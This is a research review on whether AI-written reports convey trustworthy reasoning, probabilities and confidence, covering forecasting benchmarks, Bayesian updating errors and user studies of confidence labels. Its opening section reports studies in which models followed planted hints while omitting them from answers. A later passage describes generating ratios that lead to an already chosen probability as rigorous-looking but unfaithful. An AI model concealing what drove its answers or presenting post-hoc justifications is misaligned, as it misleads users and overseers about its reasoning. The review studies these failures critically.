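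Models disclose much less in their finished answers than in their reasoning. By a keyword count, they acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and about 28.6% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them the hint came up only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't come up at all. These figures are rough, because a keyword can appear without a real admission, but they matter for lay users, who mostly see finished text. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full version.

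A slanted research question may work like one of these hints. In Young's test, the models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints about what the user believed. A report could lean towards the answer that the question suggested but give evidence as the only reason for it, as the one-sided answers in the DeepTRACE audit may have done. But the tests used multiple-choice questions with planted hints, so their rates may not apply to reports.

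Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined blatantly illogical steps in models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reviewing its own work in a separate session, flagged an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. The researchers take this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, the model also flagged illogical steps in 40 of the 56 other answers it reviewed, so it may simply flag steps too readily.

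Faithfulness matters less when the reader can check the reasons independently. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to judging a single answer. If a report gives 12 out of 80 patients as 15%, a reader can confirm the calculation without knowing how the model did it. But lay users often have to trust explanations they can't check. When a report presents its conclusion as the result of comparing five trials, a patient who can't repeat the comparison has to trust that the model made it.

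### When an explanation is informative

An explanation informs a reader only if it looks different, to that reader, when the answer is wrong. The likelihood ratio introduced earlier makes this precise:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{explanation looks convincing} \mid \text{answer is right})}{P(\text{explanation looks convincing} \mid \text{answer is wrong})}$$

Suppose 70% of a system's answers are right, and 90% of its explanations look convincing to a reader whether the answer is right or wrong. A convincing explanation then leaves the probability that an answer is right at 70%. If only 30% of the explanations for wrong answers look convincing, right answers are three times as likely as wrong ones to have a convincing explanation. Seeing one raises the odds that the answer is right from 7:3 to 7:1, or a probability of about 88%. Better writing doesn't help readers catch errors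 if it makes the explanations for right and wrong answers equally convincing.

The ratio depends on the reader as well as the text, since an expert can spot errors that a lay user can't. Similarly, Palod and colleagues found that participants who were familiar with a problem gained most from the model's reasoning or its summary, while those who doubted they could solve it gained most from arguments for and against.

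In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions that a careful reader could notice. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Readers could see the problem without outside knowledge because both numbers were in the same short paragraph.

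People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't deliberately inserted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference. None of the correct answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers.

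About seven in ten readers accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, even in a single paragraph of at most 180 words. Contradictions are harder to spot in a long report, where the conflicting numbers may be many pages apart.

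## Are the probabilities and updates in AI reports well founded?

The probabilities and updates in AI reports can be well founded, but only for some questions. The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that are soon settled, such as whether a share price will rise this month. Nobody can score the probabilities given for contested questions that are never settled, and tests of how language models revise their beliefs give reasons for doubt. Lay users see the same kind of percentage for both kinds of question.

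### How an update works

As described earlier, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Suppose a report asks whether a company knew about a fault before it recalled a product. The system starts at 20%, which is odds of 1:4. It then finds three news articles suggesting that the company knew, each three times as likely to appear if the company knew as if it didn't. The odds become

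$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = \frac{27}{4}$$

which is a probability of 27/31, or 87%.

Now suppose all three newspapers reprinted the same news agency story. The second and third articles add nothing, because they would have appeared whether or not the story was true. Only one ratio counts, so the odds are 3:4 and the probability is 43%. The displayed arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the error is in treating the articles as independent.

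To avoid this error, the system has to estimate how much more probable the second article is if the company knew than if it didn't, given that the first has appeared. For a pure reprint, the ratio is 1. If the second newspaper also did some reporting of its own, the ratio is between 1 and 3, and someone has to guess the exact value.

A reader usually can't see where the prior came from either. If the system had started at 5%, three independent articles would have raised the probability to only 59%. The ratios are also judgments. With a prior of 20% and ratios of 2 instead of 3, the result is 67%.

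The calculation doesn't include evidence the system never looked for or hypotheses it left out. For example, perhaps only a supplier knew about the fault, and journalists confused the two companies. That would explain the articles just as well, but a calculation that compares only "the company knew" with "nobody knew" can't take it into account.

### When careful people disagree

People run into the same problems. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) is an analysis made by people that sets out each step of its calculation. It gives an 89% probability that researchers developed the virus and that it then escaped from a laboratory.

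The analysis started by giving this hypothesis 0.7%. It gave 78% to natural spillover from animals to people, 6% to a natural virus that infected researchers, and 16% to a deliberately released bioweapon. It then adjusted the probabilities for each piece of evidence. These are the factors that changed the odds of lab escape against natural spillover:

| Evidence | Factor in favour of lab escape |
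|---|---|
| The outbreak began in Wuhan, home of a major coronavirus laboratory | × 20 |
| No natural source nearby, but early cases at a market | ÷ 2 |
| The virus shares parts with two different viruses | × 8 |
| It has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter cells | × 8 |
| It was well adapted to humans from the start | × 2 |
| The laboratory's safety procedures seemed lax | × 2 |
| The laboratory seemed to distance itself from the outbreak | × 2 |
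| China's response wasn't transparent | × 1.5 |
| No whistleblowers or records have emerged | ÷ 2.4 |

The factors combine to 3,200, which turns odds of about 111 to 1 against lab escape into about 28 to 1 in favour.

The two factors of 8 both concern unusual features of the same genome. If these features were completely dependent, only one factor would count, and the probability of lab escape would fall from 89% to about 62%. When a reader asked about dependent evidence, Rootclaim replied that it groups related information to account for this. Another reader couldn't tell where the 16% for a bioweapon came from, and the page says there are no known deliberate releases of a virus in modern history.

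Rootclaim offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, and in 2024 an opponent took up the offer in a series of debates about the virus's origin. *Practically-A-Book Review*, an account of the debates on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that both judges decided for natural spillover. Around the same time, a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, studied the question and put natural spillover at 75%. Alexander raised his own probability of natural spillover from about 50% to 90%. Rootclaim published a new analysis that gave lab escape a higher probability than before.

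Much of the disagreement concerned the early cases at Wuhan's Huanan market. Rootclaim's opponent argued that a leaked virus had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first showing up there, because about 1 in 10,000 of the city's residents worked at the market. Rootclaim considered the market cases negligible as evidence. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, Levin argued that the pattern of cases among the market's vendors favored a leak by a factor of 12. He multiplied this by three other factors to reach odds of 14,900 to 1 in favor of a laboratory accident.

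So the same cases counted as overwhelming evidence against a leak, as no evidence, and as fairly strong evidence for a leak. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, responds to Levin's result with "I don't know" and attributes the difficulty more to the likelihoods than to the priors.

Rootclaim also objected that factors as large as 10,000 are rarely justified, because the analyst may have made a mistake. A DNA match can't be billion-to-one evidence of guilt, even if the test has only a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a random person, because laboratories mix up samples far more often than that.

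The same limit applies to AI reports. If a system wrongly records a page as supporting a false claim 10% of the time, its note that a page supports a claim can't have a likelihood ratio above 10, however authoritative the page is. Because the links in the audits above so often failed to support their sentences, one source should rarely change a report's probabilities much.

One of the opponent's slides repeated the wire-story error on a larger scale, multiplying the probabilities of about twenty stages to get roughly 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, though Alexander suspects it was partly meant to provoke Rootclaim. To illustrate the problem, Alexander gives the example of two odd choices in the design of the furin cleavage site, with chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20. Multiplying them gives 1 in 200, but scientists who made one odd choice there may have been more likely to make the other.

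The judges had doubts about the calculations, although both included one in their decisions. One wrote of such methods, "I think they maximize legibility, not objectivity". That description also fits displayed updates, which can help a lay user see where two analysts disagree but not which of them is right.

### How to score a forecast

When a question does get an answer, researchers can compare the forecast with it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

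$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Some researchers convert the score to a Brier Index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

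*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee calibration. A system that assigned 99% to events that happen 90% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.098, barely worse than the 0.090 it would get by assigning 90%. But a patient who reads "99%" would believe the risk of error is 1 in 100 when it is 1 in 10, which could change a decision about surgery.

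A reader needs probabilities that are calibrated and also higher for events that happen than for those that don't. The report in the earlier example, which marks every claim 80%, can be calibrated but gives true and false claims the same probability.

### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

The main public comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions, such as whether a politician will leave office, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest come from databases of figures such as share prices.

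In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human record that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

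A less obvious problem is that forecasters on the market questions are shown the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by copying that price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

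This matters for research reports because most questions lay users ask have no market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked a research agent's search tools, so an agent might do considerably better without a price. Still, the results for market questions mainly show how well a system can improve on a good estimate it was given.

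*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests a system that works more like the AI tools that write research reports. The system, called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it records a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy ran it on 400 past ForecastBench questions and restricted its searches to pages from before the forecast date.

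The system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, compared with 69.9 for a simple baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies. Most of the improvement came from the database questions. On the market questions, the system's lead over the market price could be due to chance. Tests on past questions can also overstate a system's accuracy if its searches return information from after the forecast date. Murphy's audit found such information in 1.5% of the search results that the system kept.

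In a smaller sample of 80 questions, the system's stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 8 percentage points on average. This is decent calibration, particularly since some of the gap would arise by chance with so few questions.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters also beat the bots in all four quarterly contests held on the forecasting platform Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead in February and projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

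On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results because the contests aren't strict head-to-head trials. Although its author works with an AI forecasting company, the article warns that AI agents sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning.

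Most of these results come from specialized systems, which may combine several models or have access to paid databases. Percentages in reports from general research products are not necessarily as reliable.

### The best forecasts don't come from displayed arithmetic

Most AI forecasters don't multiply likelihood ratios as in the example above, though a lay user might expect a good forecaster to do so. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method based on likelihoods, notes that many systems have a language model read all the evidence together and produce a final forecast. Murphy's system also relies on the model to choose each new probability, and he calls the process only "Bayesian-inspired".

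Murphy also tested the textbook method. He had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and then if it weren't. The two ratings gave a likelihood ratio. To reduce double counting, he raised each ratio to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying. In the wire-story example, $\alpha = 1/3$ would make three articles count as one.

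The best version of explicit updating used $\alpha = 0.35$ and scored 65.7 on the Brier Index. The ordinary version of Murphy's system scored 70.4 on the same evidence, and the starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. Explicit updating therefore improved on the starting probabilities by only about a third as much as the model did by forming an overall impression. Murphy chose $\alpha$ on the same questions he used for scoring, which should have favoured the explicit method.

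Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked even worse. The ratios were too large, and evidence for an event often counted against it.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on four models, and the one that asked for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts less accurate, according to accelxr's *Automated Oracle*. The models may have written text that looked like Bayesian updating without weighing the evidence that way.

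Showing each ratio therefore gives readers something to inspect, but the report's final probability may be less accurate than one the model simply states. Developers of research products could instead let the model state a probability and then generate ratios that lead to it. That calculation would look rigorous but, like the unfaithful reasoning described earlier, would not explain how the model reached the probability.

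### Questions that nobody can score

The evidence for AI forecasting comes from questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest time horizons. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

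Many questions in research reports have no date on which everyone will learn the answer. A report might give a 70% probability that a policy reduced crime, that a diet caused an illness or that COVID-19 began in a laboratory. The judges in the Rootclaim debate decided who won the money, but their verdict can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

The answers to other questions come too late to help. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system made by the company FutureSearch whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and listed as reasons the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the tight timetable of the project he had asked about, the chance that many people might not use the treatments, and the difficulty of measuring the result.

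The reasons are sensible, but they don't show why the answer is 7% instead of 2% or 15%. Alexander would have to wait 14 years to score the forecast, and a single outcome would reveal very little about the system's calibration.

A good record on short questions is some evidence that a system can weigh information, but it is unclear how far that skill carries over to other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. It also treats long-term forecasting by AI as unproven. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so a strong overall record can hide a poor one in a particular field.

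### Two tests of an update history

Even when a question has no answer, researchers can check whether a system's updates are consistent with each other. A well-founded probability shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If the next search will predictably raise the probability from 20% to 30% on average, there is already reason to report 30%. Mathematicians call a sequence without such drift a martingale.

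Return to the company and its faulty product, with a prior of 20%. Suppose a search will find a news story with a 60% chance if the company knew and a 20% chance if it didn't. The search then has a 28% chance of finding the story. If it does, the probability should rise to 43%. If it doesn't, the probability should fall to 11%. The average is still 20%:

$$0.28 \times 43\% + 0.72 \times 11\% \approx 20\%$$

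Suppose instead that whenever the story exists, the system finds three copies and counts them all. The probability then rises to 87% instead of 43%. Even if the system handles failed searches correctly, its average probability after the search is now 32%. Someone who examined many such histories would see the probabilities rising more than they should, without learning what the companies knew.

**How much movement is too much?** Once a question resolves, researchers can apply a further test to the size of the changes. They square each change in the probability, including the final jump to 0 or 1, and add up the squares. If the first forecast is $p$ and the probabilities are well founded, the sum should average

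$$p(1-p)$$

This follows from the lack of drift. If earlier changes don't predict later ones, the sum of the squared changes equals, on average, the squared distance from the first forecast, $p$, to the outcome. That distance is $1-p$ with probability $p$, and $p$ with probability $1-p$, so its average square is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

A sum that is too large on average suggests that the system overreacts and then reverses itself, while one that is too small suggests that it updates too slowly and has to keep moving in the same direction. Poorly calibrated first forecasts can also make the average too large or too small, even if the system updates correctly.

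Murphy describes a run in which his system estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after the system read that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the system found that President Trump had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. The final forecast was 28%, and WorldAtlas didn't make the change.

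The squared changes are:

$$0.45^2 + 0.60^2 + 0.37^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.78$$

The average for a first forecast of 50% should be 0.25, so the probability moved about three times as much as expected. A sound forecaster will sometimes produce a history like this by chance, so only a consistent excess across many questions would show a problem.

According to Murphy, the last change, from 65% to 28%, came when the model finally combined two doubts about the website's old-fashioned maps while preparing its answer. No new discovery prompted it. A reader who saw the drop in an update history would look for a new source to explain it and find none.

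The system's forecasts also varied between runs. Across five runs on this question, they averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone who orders one report sees only one of these forecasts and can't tell how much it depended on which pages the agent happened to open.

These tests can reveal bad updating, but passing them doesn't prove that a system is informative. A system that started at 50% and never changed its estimate would pass both. The tests concern averages over many questions, so a reader with one report can't run them, but a company that stores thousands of update histories could.

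### Do language models pass?

Language models often fail the drift test. Early work, such as *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), found violations in simple statistical tasks. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) brought the test closer to ordinary reasoning. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, disputed opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper.

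A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it favoured a conclusion. The study then checked whether the starting belief predicted the direction of the next change, which it shouldn't in a sound reasoner. A positive score means that models tend to move further towards the answer they already leaned towards, whether "yes" or "no".

When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. With a score of 0.103, a model that starts 50 points higher on one question than on another would also move about 5 points further up at the next step. Over many steps, this could add up to a large and unjustified gain in confidence. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average.

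Random errors in measuring the starting beliefs can't easily explain this pattern, because they would tend to produce negative scores. More entrenched models also made less accurate forecasts. The drift was worst on disputed opinions, where no outcome will ever reveal it.

When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 combinations showed significant drift, but debate didn't remove the drift for the other types of question.

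He and colleagues studied how models' beliefs changed during reasoning, without letting them search for new evidence. Current research agents are newer, and a surprising search result may lead them to revise their first guess. But agents also choose their own searches. If an agent's first guess affects what it looks for, as in the experiment on search order, the new evidence could reinforce that guess instead of correcting it.

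## What do readers do with an AI's stated confidence?

Readers believe an answer slightly more when the AI states high confidence and slightly less when it expresses doubt, whether or not the answer is right. They also disagree about what a confidence score means. People can learn how much to trust a particular system's scores. In the experiments where they learned this, though, they found out after every attempt whether the AI had been right, and readers of research reports rarely get that feedback.

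### What people take "85% confident" to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* reports interviews from March 2025 with eight Americans aged 16 to 29, all of whom used AI at least once a week. The participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects, in which one reply was marked as high confidence and the next as low confidence. Some versions gave the confidence as a number, 85% or 30%.

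All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they understood confidence differently. Some read the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how well the answer agreed with the sources. One took high confidence to mean the system had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

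These readings lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and carries a score of 85%. If 85% is the share of claims that are accurate, three are wrong. If it is the chance that the whole answer is right, the answer probably has no errors. If it measures agreement with the sources, it doesn't show whether the sources are right. If readers think it means the system has already checked everything, they have no reason to check the answer themselves.

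Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is. Most of them preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, although some objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system arrived at it. Some sensibly used the score to decide how much research to do themselves.

In May 2025 the researchers also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident in an answer about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online, looked at the AI's sources or read what others had written on the topic. The survey doesn't show why so few asked. Its figures on checking are self-reported, and roughly 95% of respondents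 said they verify answers at least some of the time, which fits poorly with the click records described earlier.

### High confidence on right and wrong answers

The researchers then ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 US adults. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure medicine. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg.

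Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability. The rest had a "high" or "low" confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same information, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the stated confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right.

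Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Among participants who saw a statement of confidence, answers with high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers with low confidence 3.62. The stated confidence was unrelated to whether an answer was correct, but it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers found no sign that its effect differed between correct and wrong answers.

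The design partly guaranteed that result, because uninformative labels can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Labels that usually matched the truth would help more, but perhaps not by much. If high confidence had appeared only on right answers and low confidence only on wrong ones, the two effects together would have made a difference of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

The type of indicator mattered little, and ratings with an indicator were often no different from ratings without one. Participants trusted percentages slightly less than high and low labels or source icons, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whether the dose given was correct or wrong.

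Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, with the largest falls after confident errors. One interviewee had predicted being "very mad" about such an error. Companies therefore have a reason not to overstate their AI's confidence, but only if users discover the mistakes.

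The participants rated a single screenshot and didn't have to make a decision, so the effects could be larger or smaller when people act on an answer. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. This is a possible conflict of interest, though a finding that confidence labels have little effect doesn't obviously promote any company's product.

### Doubt in words

An AI's expressions of doubt can help when people are able to check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer unaided. (Kim also led the later experiment with the fictional AI Theta.) Participants could use any resource they liked. Most also saw an AI's answers, half of them correct, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's search chatbot in July 2023.

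Half of the answers began with an expression of uncertainty, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for another ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose at random which answers began this way.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
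| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Their confidence in its answers also fell, from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5. The effects of impersonal doubt were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people seem to have accepted about half of its wrong answers instead of about two thirds, and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. These figures are rough because the published rates behind them are estimates from a statistical model, not simple averages. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attributed the gain in accuracy to fewer accepted errors. But people whose AI expressed doubt did no better than people with no AI, who searched the web on 93% of the questions. People whose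 AI never expressed doubt searched on only 19%.

The doubt probably helped by prompting people to check other sources, since it was unrelated to whether an answer was right and so can't have shown them which answers were wrong. In the group with first-person doubt, people reported searching the web on 34% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt and on 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both, which suggests that seeing occasional doubt made them more careful throughout. In the screenshot experiment, by contrast, people had only the screenshot to judge from.

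People were also less willing to use a system that expressed first-person doubt, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for one that didn't. One participant complained that the answers expressing doubt were "very non-committal". A company that adds honest doubt to its system's answers may lose customers to one that doesn't. Li and Aral's coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain passages also lowered trust.

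### Learning what a score is worth

A system's confidence scores can be useful even when they are badly calibrated, if the reader knows how to correct them. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to do this. Its 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, got immediate feedback, and earned one cent for each correct judgment. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only clue.

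Each of the four versions of the AI was right half the time. The table shows each version's typical scores and how often people judged it correctly.

| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
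| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who faced the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the last ten rounds they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, because they had learned to treat a score of 60% from this AI as a warning. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of participants who saw them hadn't learned the pattern by the end, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

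To estimate what people believed before any feedback, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a stated confidence $c$ becomes a perceived accuracy $v$:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its score. At a stated 50% the last term is zero, so the result depends only on $b$. The average starting value of $b$ was 0.60, so people took a stated 50% to mean an accuracy of about 65%. With the average starting value of $w$, 0.69, the formula gives about 50% for a stated 30% and about 89% for a stated 90%. If that holds for reports, readers interpret high scores nearly as stated but substantially overestimate accuracy when scores are low.

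The experiment made learning unusually easy, because someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. A real system's confidence scores for right and wrong answers are likely to overlap much more, so readers would need more examples to see the difference.

**Learning from outcomes alone.** People learn more slowly when they have no scores and must estimate a system's accuracy from its successes and failures. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for ten rounds each of grammar checking (where it was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%). After each round, people saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

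Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. For example, take a user who starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from four earlier answers. After one wrong answer, the estimate should fall to

$$\frac{0.60 \times 4}{4 + 1} = 48\%$$

To work out how firmly each person held the starting belief, the researchers asked how one right or wrong answer would change it. A typical participant would have stopped at about 54%, so people moved less than their own predictions implied.

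Users also carried beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. A user who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. This misled people here because the assistant's accuracy differed so much between tasks. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, which seems too strict, since good work on one task is some evidence of a system's general quality. People who expected the assistant to be right were also more likely to let it answer for them.

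### From a probability to a decision

Readers who understand a probability may still not act on it as its designers expect. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast chance of rain. Another 175 people played loan officers who saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Everyone worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

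Calibrating the percentages barely changed how closely people's decisions followed them. However, the original percentages were off by only about 9 points on average for rain and 6 for loans, so the result might be different for a badly miscalibrated system.

Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers deliberately exaggerated the calibrated percentages. They based this on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

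$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, an estimate for Americans from an international survey, people treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. So for people to act as if the chance were 79%, the system has to display about 90%.

In a research report, this trick will mislead any reader who takes the displayed number literally. Nizri and colleagues also measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, which doesn't show whether people made better decisions. People said they trusted the original, calibrated and exaggerated percentages about equally.

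Most sentences in a report give no probability, and people respond differently to verdicts without one. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 participants estimated from photographs of faces the chance that each person was over 21. An AI then gave its verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates.

People changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a strong belief, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong belief. This was true even of participants who had received details of the AI's accuracy. Bayes' rule predicts larger changes for people who are unsure. If the AI's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, someone at 50% should move 30 points, to 80%, while someone at 5% should move only 12 points, to 17%.

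Judging a stranger's age is quite different from holding a considered view about a medicine, and some of these strong beliefs may have been hasty guesses. But if readers of reports respond similarly, an unhedged statement that contradicts a correct belief could do more harm than one on a question where the reader has no firm view.

### Picking up the AI's level of confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also affect the judgments readers later make on their own. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 images, seeing the true answer after each, then saw an AI's predictions for another 100, and finally worked without help.

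The AI was right about 94% of the time, but its original percentages were more cautious than its accuracy justified. One group saw these percentages, a second saw calibrated ones, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the over-cautious percentages became better calibrated. Its average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, roughly equivalent to a typical gap shrinking from 25 percentage points to 20. The other two groups hardly changed. Before seeing the AI, participants classified about 70% of the cells correctly, yet nearly half of their estimates were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Novices can't justify such certainty, though a system that is right 94% of the time can.

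Participants picked up a general level of caution but didn't learn which cells were hard to classify. Their ability to tell the two types apart improved no more than that of the other groups. The study tested them on a single task in a single session, so the caution may not last or extend to other topics. The paper does not recommend secretly misreporting a model's confidence. It argues that the calibrated probability should stay available and that any version adjusted for teaching should be clearly disclosed.

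### One report at a time

Someone who reads an occasional report gets almost none of the practice these experiments provided. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people find out the truth late or never. Their participants saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. A person who orders one report a month and eventually learns whether one claim in each was true would need more than four years to see as many. By then the company would probably have changed the model, and what the reader had learned might no longer apply.

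Learning to discount one product's confidence scores may not help a reader interpret another's, because the scores can measure different things. Some scores, like the one by Yuan and colleagues, don't estimate the chance that a claim is true.

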